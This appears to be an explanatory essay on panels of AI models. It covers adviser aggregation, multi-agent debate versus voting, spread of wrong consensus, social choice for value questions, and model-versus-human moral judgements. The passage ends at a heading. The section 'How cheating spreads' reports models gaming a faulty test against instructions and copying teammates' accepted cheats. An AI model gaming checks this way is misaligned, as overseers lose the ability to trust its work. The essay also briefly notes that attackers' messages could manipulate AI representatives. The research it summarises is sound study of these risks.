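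Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor results after 3–2 splits to confusion. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 majority of independent advisers provides only as much evidence as one adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out. Yet participants followed these majorities much less often than they followed a single adviser. They may have overreacted to visible disagreement, or they may have been sensible, since advisers tend to split on hard cases, where even the majority is less reliable than usual.

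Their description of the response to unanimous panels as overreliance is also questionable. If the advisers and the participant err independently, a participant who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with a 5–0 panel should expect the panel to be right 97% of the time. For a 4–1 panel the figure is 88%, which would mean participants gave the advice too little weight. These figures are too high for the real panels, because the advisers learned from the same data and probably shared errors. But unanimous advice was usually right in the experiment, and following it generally improved accuracy.

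The danger is clearest when the panel is unanimous and wrong. On the income task, participants who had the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, compared with 60% when the advisers split 2–1 against them. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could exploit this by adding AI advisers to create an artificial majority. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them.

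The best way to present a divided panel is still an open question. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays: the individual verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, and a single combined answer with all the verdicts available on request. They add that a minority warning of a serious risk should stay visible even when the display gives a combined answer. If two of 14 programs report cancer, the majority is probably right that there is none, but the patient may still want another scan.

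## Whether models should confer before they decide

The 14 programs that split over a patient's scan could exchange reasons before giving a final verdict. People who favour this expect a program that missed a shadow on the scan to correct its answer once another points it out. Those who prefer to poll the programs separately reply that a vote is informative because the programs answer independently, and that discussion destroys this independence.

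### From Delphi to debate

The Delphi technique, which some builders of expert systems borrowed from human groups, is a compromise between these views. The experts answer separately, then see the facilitator's summary. The summary is anonymous, so a senior expert carries no extra weight.

Fraser, Hipel and colleagues (1989), in *An architecture for integrating expert systems*, gave the facilitator's job to a program. When expert systems that help to control a complex system make conflicting recommendations, this "conflict resolver" uses "Delphi-like mediation" to find a compromise. They proved that it always reaches a consistent recommendation, which is useful because an operator cannot open and close the same valve at once. But a consistent recommendation can still be wrong, for example if all the expert systems rely on the same broken pressure gauge.

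Language models can exchange reasons in ordinary prose without a mediator. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although usually nobody has to defend a particular side. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a standard version:

1. Each member answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. A program sends each member the question again, together with the members' latest answers.
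3. All members answer again at the same time, and each may keep or change its answer.
4. The program either repeats steps 2 and 3 or counts the latest answers and returns the most common one.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. Suppose three members answer 42, 42 and 45. The third then reads two solutions that arrive at 42. It may switch because it finds a mistake in its own work or only because the other two agree, and the final count is 3–0 in both cases.

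### Voting or consensus

*Debate or Vote* ends each debate with a majority vote. Other systems require consensus, so the models keep refining an answer until enough of them accept it. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares the two approaches. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. This may be because each model can add remembered facts to a shared answer, while repeated revision can spoil correct reasoning.

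Adding members improved the results, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse. The paper also tests two ways to keep the answers varied. In All-Agents Drafting, every member writes its own solution before any contact with the others, which raised performance by up to 3.3%. Collective Improvement, which lets members refine their solutions over several rounds but limits what they can communicate, raised it by up to 7.4%. Since both methods work by restricting contact, their success partly supports the case for separate polling.

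### Separating the discussion from the vote

A panel that debates and then votes may beat a single model because of the debate or because of the vote. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any discussion. They used five copies of a model and averaged the results over seven tests.

| Average accuracy (%) | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
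|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Debate beat a single copy of the model, but a plain vote did better than both. For Qwen, the whole difference between the vote and debate came from a test of simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two were almost level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points without the arithmetic test.

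Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which members treat one another's answers as evidence but cannot judge the reasoning. Suppose each of five members has an urn with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". A member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so its first answer is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds a matching ball for each of the five answers, including its own. On average, three of the new balls are marked "right", so the expected share of "right" balls stays at 60%. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

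However, all five urns receive the same new balls, so the members' later answers are no longer independent. In this example, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the round and 66.7% after it. Average accuracy in the experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. But the model assumes that an argument has no effect beyond that of the answer it supports, and defenders of debate deny this.

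A model may also change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three conditions.

| | Answers changed, disputed questions (%) | Members' accuracy, disputed questions (%) | Majority accuracy, all questions (%) |
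|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88 | 76.22 |
| Reconsidering alone | 36.98 | 42.17 | 77.35 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 46.85 | 44.48 | 77.18 |
| Seeing their answers and reasons | 50.56 | 45.87 | 77.35 |

When members reconsidered alone, more than a third of the answers changed. Reading the others' reasons made individual members more accurate, but the majority answer was right no more often than when members reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Discussion also required 57% more text.

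Hao and colleagues then controlled how many of a member's four peers were right. The member's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Discussion therefore worked best when most peers were already right, and in those cases a vote would usually have given the right answer anyway.

### What agreement is worth after a debate

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) also compared debate with reconsidering alone, using three copies of each of three small models. Debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. But all three copies gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the panel settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83%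 of the time.

On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. A unanimous verdict after a debate should therefore not count as three separate opinions. This doesn't show that the debate did harm, because copies that always end up agreeing are right or wrong together, and would count as one vote even if they had all changed their answers for good reasons.

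Peers' reasoning had some effect on members beyond that of the peers' answers, and it seems to have mattered more than the reasoning members wrote themselves. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer had more than twice the effect of the bare answer, although reasoning often gives the answer away. Batra and colleagues also made members answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Qwen had already made 65% of the changes that followed debate by that point, compared with 22% of the changes it made alone, so much of the reasoning it wrote in debate came after the choice it appeared to explain.

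Telling members to challenge one another may change the tone more than the outcome. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had panels discuss 50 political and social questions that have no agreed answer. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when prompted to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when prompted to attack the other position. Yet members ended a debate with the same choice they started with 92% to 97% of the time. A heated transcript is therefore poor evidence that members have reconsidered their positions.

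Debate also did badly in *SLMJury*, where small models judged whether a student's solution was right. Three judges gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member. The best debate was among copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.04%, while the same model alone scored 87.81%. The best debate among different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member.

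According to the study, this happens because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to exchange, so a confident wrong critique can overturn a right verdict. The judges had also all seen the official answer, so they had even less to learn from one another. The result may not apply to other kinds of judging. In *Reasoning Jury*, where the juries also discussed their cases, several juries beat their best member.

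### Conversations between different models

Most of these debates were between copies of one model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chat room, where they exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. The models estimated how many disks were in a jar, rated 100 research papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI system's work, and forecast 44 results from the 2026 football World Cup.

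In all four tasks, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same three models' first answers. For the jars, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Models that saw one another's estimates but could not talk also improved, though by less. The football forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market's, but 44 events are too few to rule out a modest difference.

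Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking in the two tasks where the researchers tried them. The copies had the same chance to reconsider as the mixed groups, so reconsideration alone probably doesn't explain why the mixed groups improved. Talking may have exposed errors that the models did not share, or given more weight to whichever model was better at the task.

The best single model still beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks, but which model was best varied by task. It was Google's for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the papers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also found that discussion helped only groups of different models, whose forecasts improved by about 4%.

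### How a wrong majority spreads

Errors can last much longer when models keep rewriting a shared record. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studied records with 16 copies of one entry, such as whether a software feature was switched on. At the start, 14 copies were wrong. At each ordinary step, a model read three randomly drawn copies without access to the original source, and its answer replaced another randomly chosen copy.

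Gupta first tested how two models responded to different numbers of wrong reports. Each figure in the table is out of 96 answers.

| Wrong reports among the three | Wrong answers, GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong answers, GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 |
| 3 | 96 | 90 |

GPT-4.1 mini almost always followed the majority. That is reasonable for a reader with no other evidence, but it makes errors reinforce themselves. If a share x of the copies is wrong, the majority of three random copies is wrong with probability

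3x² − 2x³

With 14 of the 16 copies wrong, x is 0.875, and the probability that a rewritten copy is wrong is even higher, at 0.957. With only four wrong, the probability is 0.156, and the errors tend to die out because x, now 0.25, is below the tipping point of one half.

A check of the source corrects the copy being checked, but the majority can later overwrite the correction. For a reader that always follows the majority, Gupta calculated that nine checks of randomly chosen copies bring the expected number of wrong copies just below eight, but the record then recovers fully only 52% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 23 checks, partly because some checks fall on copies that are already right. Gupta also tried making 12 checks early, late or at regular intervals with the two real models, but the comparison was inconclusive.

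Checking each of the 16 copies once would remove every error, but reading the source once and writing its value to all of them is better. This suggests that a panel member who has looked up the answer should share the source with everyone, because one more correct vote may not outweigh the wrong ones.

However, a correct minority does not always lose. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three-member debates with votes taken without discussion, when some members have received false information. On 114 questions of moral judgement, debate scored 81% with one misled member, while voting scored 88% to 89%. With two misled members, debate scored 56% and voting 33% to 35%. Discussion apparently spread the false information in the first case and helped the better-informed member in the second. The same comparisons showed no clear difference on factual questions.

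### How cheating spreads

Members who read one another's work can also copy ways of getting round a check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave models programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. A model could obey by submitting correct code anyway or by reporting the fault.

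GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of members cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the members who saw them cheated.

Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, since the same cheat spread far more when the record marked it as accepted than when it did not. Even rejected cheats spread, perhaps because the record contains working code that passes the faulty test. Anyone running such a team should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from the record as well as label them.

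Vaid also built networks of 256 members, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours. One planted member cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and members with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest members posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, 61 of 80 members cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

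The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no model cheated.

### When talk adds information

In most of these debates, every member had the same question and material, so members could offer each other better arguments but seldom new facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave members different facts. In one task, four members must decide whether to evacuate people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City and East Town are well prepared and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

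Each member is also told something that the others are not. One is told that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third is told that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, while the driveway to North Hill is still open.

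Voting without discussion fails when no member has enough of the facts to decide correctly. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts from the start. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

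The models could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they tended to settle on the information they all had from the start. Li and colleagues found that larger groups did worse and that a more structured way of communicating helped substantially. Because they designed the tasks so that models answering separately would fail, the results do not show how often real panels face this problem. Where it does arise, the best remedy is to give every member all the evidence. If that is impossible, members should probably list their facts before any of them proposes an answer.

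Giving models different information helps only if it bears on the question. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, giving forecasters different material did not increase the benefit of discussion, perhaps because the material, summaries of online comments, was of little use. Qian reports that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debates helped a model acting as judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Without that difference in access, the results were mixed.

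Discussion can also help when there is a way to check the answers. Choi and colleagues tested this by using an answer key to make any member that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead of the key, the best result was 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote. An answer key is rarely available in practice, but a proof checker can serve the same purpose in mathematics, and reliable tests can in programming.

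When copies of one model have read the same material and nobody can check the answer, discussion mostly draws the minority towards the majority. A vote on their separate answers is then usually about as accurate and takes less computation. Panels of different models can gain more from discussion, but they should still record each member's answer before it starts. If a 2–1 split becomes unanimous, the user can see that only two members reached the answer on their own.

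## Whether machines may vote on questions of value

A proof checker can settle a disagreement between models about a proof, but no such check can settle whether a hospital should give its last intensive-care bed to the younger patient or to the one who arrived first. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, note that a vote may only be a way to reach a compromise among people who want different things. The jury theorem does not support such a vote, because it assumes that there is a right answer.

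Researchers have proposed three ways to handle questions of value. A panel of models could serve as evidence of what people think. The people affected by a decision could supply all the judgements. Or programs could represent particular people, or apply a voting rule to human input, without having a vote of their own.

Two cases help to test these proposals. If people split 60 to 40 over the hospital bed and every model reports the majority's view, the models vote 100 to 0, and the result no longer shows the minority's view. If a panel contains ten runs of one model and one run each of three others, the ten runs win every vote on which they agree.

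### Models as evidence of human opinion

Language models learn from the writing of a vast number of people, including many kinds of moral argument, so their judgements may reflect what people in general believe. Pooling several models should cancel some of the quirks each has from its own training. A panel of models can also answer in minutes, while a good survey takes weeks.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools several models' moral judgements into a consensus. When the researchers combined four ordinary models with an unreliable one that gave extreme answers, a plain average came closest to the unreliable model's answers. Their own method gave that model a low rating. But without known correct answers, such a method might also rate a sincere minority view as unreliable.

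The 60–40 split shows a more basic problem. Even if every model is right about what most people think, the vote is still 100 to 0. Adding models doesn't help if each one picks the larger side. *CrowdLLM* (2025) cites an earlier study in which language models' votes led to less diverse outcomes in simulated elections.

A better method would be to ask each model what share of people holds each view. If three models answer 55%, 60% and 65%, the average is 60%, which still shows that a minority disagrees. The panel then estimates a fact about people, which a survey can check. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead builds a distribution from the separate judgements of ten models, though its models matched people less well where people agreed less.

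Pooling also cannot correct a bias that the models share from their training. People who write a lot online influence the training data more than people who write little, and developers then shape the models further. If this makes every model overstate support for one side by ten points, the average will overstate it by ten points too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls models "descriptive mirrors of their data and design" and warns against treating its benchmark of their values as a representative sample of human values.

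Even a perfect estimate would show only what people believe, not whether they are right, and many societies once accepted slavery. The most defensible use of such a panel is probably to decide what to ask real people. *Beyond Majority*, an MIT thesis, uses simulated respondents to look for policy wordings that more groups might accept. It uses the results to screen ideas, not to forecast public opinion.

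### Asking the people affected

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the people whom an AI system will affect, and focus mainly on how developers train language models. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, a program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this method merges their judgements without anyone having openly chosen how. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that the method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, when people may have different values.

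Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the voting rule openly. Several people would rank the same replies, developers would merge the rankings using that rule, and the reward model would learn from the result. Those people should represent everyone affected. Developers could choose them using the methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or the people affected could elect them. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to produce a fairer system with fewer blind spots and wider acceptance.

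When people vote, the 40% are recorded, but they may still have no influence on the model's behaviour. If majority rule selects a single reply, the model will give the majority's answer every time. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, so the training data no longer show the split.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss several remedies. A model could list a few typical answers or vary its answer from one conversation to the next, and groups with very different values could have separate systems. These remedies suit a chatbot better than a hospital, because a hospital with one bed left can give it to only one patient, even if it can explain both views about who should get it.

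The greatest practical difficulty is that people cannot vote on every question put to a model. Conitzer and colleagues therefore also suggest training a program to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply. They would then combine its predictions for a representative sample of people, which comes close to letting machines represent those people.

### Machines as representatives

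Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to stand in for individuals in group discussions. In the original discussions, three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. A digital representative writes the opinion or criticism that an absent participant would have written.

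Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative should lead to outcomes that are, on average, as good for everyone as those the person's own participation would have produced, even if it doesn't copy the person's words. This standard sensibly allows differences in wording, but it can be too lenient about votes. If the only procedure is a majority vote, representatives who turned a 60–40 split into 100–0 would pass, because the same side wins. Testing them under several procedures or checking each vote against the person's own would be stricter.

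If every representative is faithful, 100 of them preserve the 60–40 split, but differences in accuracy between the majority and the minority can distort it. If the programs correctly predict 95% of the majority's votes but only 75% of the minority's, the count becomes 67 to 33. Such a difference is plausible, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model it tested represented minority views less well than other views when summarising public opinion.

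The result also depends on what the developer tells the programs to do. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two old ideas of political representation. A delegate votes as the voter would, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be in the voter's interest. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then either predicted each person's vote or estimated how each outcome would affect that person in the short and long term.

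When the models acted as trustees who gave most weight to the long term, rather than as delegates, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The changes were largest for Republican and low-income profiles. The models favoured both policies when asked without any voter in mind, and expert opinion also favours limiting emissions. A trustee may therefore correct a voter's factual mistake or replace the voter's values with its own, and a reader cannot tell which from the vote alone. Because the voters were invented, there were no real votes against which to check the delegates' predictions.

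When one model represents all 100 voters, the number of votes still depends on the number of people, unlike in the case of the ten copies. But any bias in that model affects every vote it casts. Representatives also give attackers a new target. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on programs that model individual citizens' political views, warns that an attacker's messages could change how such a program behaves, and so change the collective result.

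Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object even to AI representatives that work well. They argue that a citizen can't delegate to a program the value of taking part in politics, or the chance to change her mind when she meets opponents. They also ask what reason the losing side has to accept the result. Anyone can recount a majority vote, but nobody can inspect how a language model arrived at a consensus statement. Counting the representatives' votes would answer part of this objection, but a loser could still doubt that her program voted as she would have. People would therefore need to be able to see and overrule their program's vote.

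Machines can help with questions of value without voting on them. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, which drafts possible group statements from people's written opinions, predicts how each person would rank them, and picks one with a standard voting rule. The participants then criticise the drafts and rank the statements themselves. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each group, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

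### Copies of options and copies of voters

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition in voting theory called independence of clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a set of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Under Tideman's condition, removing one clone should not affect whether an option outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

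Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor, so the Indian restaurant wins if only first choices count.

Clones of an option can also help it win. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply X to reply Y, and someone adds a copy of Y with a typing error, which everyone ranks just below Y. Under the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, X averages 1.2 points and Y averages 1.4, so the minority's reply wins. This matters for chatbots because a model can easily produce many versions of one answer, and because Halpern and colleagues show that the usual reward training, under ideal conditions, ranks replies exactly as a form of the Borda count does.

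Independence of clones concerns copies of options, so ten copies of a voter can still decide the result. The matching condition for voters is false-name-proofness, under which nobody gains by voting several times under different names. This condition is very demanding. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a theorem about voters who choose a set of objects. A false-name-proof rule that also rewards honest voting and allows every possible outcome must accept each object either when at least one voter supports it or only when all do. Such rules are immune to copies because they ignore how many people are on each side, so they cannot distinguish 60–40 from 99–1.

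Elections avoid this trade-off by checking who the voters are, which is much harder with programs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that one operator can create many agents at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that it is fairly easy to copy an entire model and make small changes to it, so copies may also differ slightly.

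One remedy is to give each model family one vote. Suppose the ten runs vote yes and the three other models, all modified versions of one freely available base model, vote no.

| What gets one vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 10 | 3 |
| Each model | 1 | 3 |
| Each base model | 1 | 1 |

The result is yes, no or a tie, depending on what counts as a family. Similar answers are weak evidence of a shared origin. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that it is generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether they come from one source or several. Bara also tested a method that counts sources by grouping similar reports. Changing how the reports were presented moved the count by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources moved it by only 0.04. Those reports concerned facts, but copies of a moral opinion would be just as hard to recognise.

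A perfect family tree would stop one developer from winning by running its model more often, but it would not restore the missing 40%, because unrelated models can all report the majority's view. Giving model families equal votes also roughly amounts to giving equal votes to the companies that build them, and it is hard to see why companies should have equal votes on a moral question.

### Why accuracy cannot choose the rule

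Researchers have no independent answer key for questions of value, so they cannot test several rules for combining judgements and keep the one that is right most often, as they can for factual questions. If they used the human majority label as the key, the test would assume majority rule from the start, and a rule that turned every 60–40 split into 100–0 would score perfectly.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

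| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Three voting rules, applied correctly to the same ballots, choose three different winners. The Borda count chooses C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first, then chooses A over B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and chooses B.

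Even if one of these options really is best, as someone who believes in moral truth might reply, that doesn't settle which voting rule to use. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if voters' errors may depend on one another, every voting rule is the best way to find the truth under some pattern of errors. The proof assumes that voters never cast a combination of ballots on which the rule would go wrong. To choose between rules, one would have to know how voters actually err about morality, and measuring that requires the correct answers, which we don't have.

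People therefore have to choose a rule for other reasons, such as how it treats unequal benefits. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the benefits makes the replies equal, while multiplying them favours the first.

Methods of combining ratings also differ in how well they resist manipulation. If three people honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The person who gave the 3 can lower the average to 4 by answering 0 instead, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues use this example to show why one might prefer medians, although the median does not reflect how much that person dislikes the reply.

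### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all five of his conditions, and replacing human voters with models does not change this. If a machine panel votes on its own views and always ranks the options consistently, the people affected are subject to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an imposed rule, which returns the same ranking whatever they want. Such a rule meets four of Arrow's conditions but violates unanimity, because it can rank x above y even if every person prefers y to x.

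The theorem does not imply that voting on values is pointless or that every rule is equally bad. The usual response is to let the group's ranking of x and y depend partly on how people rank other options, as the Borda count does. Voters could also give ratings, if one person's ratings can be compared with another's.

Sometimes people's preferences fit along a single scale, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with medical advice. If everyone has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it, majority votes between pairs of options are consistent, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Many moral disagreements involve several considerations and will not fit on one scale.

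### Who chooses the members, options and weights

Developers currently make most of these choices. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) describes companies that each choose a voting rule privately, which could make their models behave differently even if their human raters had the same preferences. It suggests that companies publish the rule with each model, but says there is no obvious way for them to agree on a common one.

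Along with the rule, they should publish the other decisions behind the vote, including who is on the panel, how many times each model runs, and whether a program acts as a delegate or a trustee. Whoever writes the options also decides which questions go to a vote, and can help or harm an option by adding a near copy of it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that individuals should decide some matters alone, whatever everyone else prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of which side to sleep on.

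Voting cannot settle all of these choices, because a vote on which rule to use itself needs a rule. For a hospital, the choices could be made by a public authority that people can remove from office, as they already are for elections. A company that makes them for a chatbot with users in many countries has no comparable mandate. It could still publish how people's views were divided beside the chosen answer, so that the 40% can see that their view was counted but lost.

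## How the moral verdicts of models compare with human ones

If a panel of models can at most be evidence of what people value, anyone who relies on it needs to know how good that evidence is. Suppose most people think a man was wrong to reveal his sister's secret because he had promised to keep it. If ten models all call him wrong because he hurt her feelings, they match the majority's verdict but give a different reason, and their unanimous vote again leaves out the minority who disagree. Researchers have compared models with people on verdicts, spread of opinion and reasons, and models match people best on verdicts.

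### Verdicts

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model judgements of the same 500 short cases. Each case required a judgement about whether an action was wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable, or which of two outcomes was better. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority on 88% to 89% of cases, and any two annotators agreed on 88%.

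A majority of three people is a more stable benchmark than one person, so these figures are not directly comparable even though they look equal. If the annotators were interchangeable, a fourth would match the majority in 88% to 93% of cases. The models therefore agree with the majority about as often as another annotator would, or slightly less often.

The three models agreed with one another on 91% of cases, so any two of them both disagreed with the human majority on about 7% of cases, compared with 1.3% if their disagreements with the majority were unrelated. If we count those disagreements as errors, the error correlation is about 0.56, and the three models are worth only 1.4 independent votes. In one case, all the annotators but none of the three models found it reasonable for a seller to think he deserves good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck.

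Other tests show wider differences. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models matched people's quick, intuitive votes on 62% to 88% of 100 dilemmas, depending on the model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 25 models with the choices of ten people in 2,262 situations with two possible actions. Even when at least eight of the ten people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of situations. For example, when a user who had not checked her savings saw a cheap trip to Iceland on sale for five more minutes, all ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking.

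Many of these situations concern tact or prudence more than morality. Ten people are also a small sample. If the public were split 60 to 40, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least eight of ten randomly chosen people agreed, so some of the apparent consensus may be due to chance.

A model's verdict also depends on how someone tells the story and what instructions the model gets. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Irrelevant edits changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts, about as many as one would expect from asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from a more neutral point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger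 effect, and verdicts under different structured instructions matched only 67.6% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many posts with less common verdicts in that test, so the figure for typical posts is probably higher. Even so, an agreement rate measured with a single prompt depends partly on the prompt.

Offering only two options can also hide agreement. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and models chose among the two options of the original dilemma and two alternatives. Models matched people much better when people chose an alternative, usually a compromise, than when they chose one of the original two.

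### The spread of opinion

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests whether models' verdicts split as people's do. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and 51,776 judgements by its users, an average of 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, the researchers collected an equal number of model verdicts. They then measured the difference between people and models in the share of verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable. If that share were 60% for people and 100% for models, the gap would be 0.40.

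A council of ten models from six families came closest to the human split, with an average gap of 0.22. The main results list the best single models at 0.25, though the appendix lists one of them, OpenAI's o1, at 0.23. The council's gap was 0.07 smaller than the ten models' average of 0.29, but only 0.01 to 0.03 smaller than the best member's. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the council's gap rose to about 0.3, and single models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", almost every time.

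Two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 through chance alone, so a gap of zero is not a realistic target. Part of the remaining gap may come from the experiment, because people had judged the original posts while the models read neutral retellings. The researchers used retellings so that the models would not recognise the forum, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that such retellings can change a verdict.

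Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models and without rewritten posts. They took one answer from each of ten models from different series. Where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 83% of the ten answers took the same side. For ten people drawn at random from an evenly divided population, the average would be about 62%. Repeated answers from a single model took the same side more than 91% of the time, so using different models restored only a little of the missing variety.

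The instructions in this test required models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences. Without them, most models tended to present both options. Someone who asks for advice without requiring a choice may therefore still get both sides, but anyone running a panel that votes must require each model to choose.

### Open-ended answers

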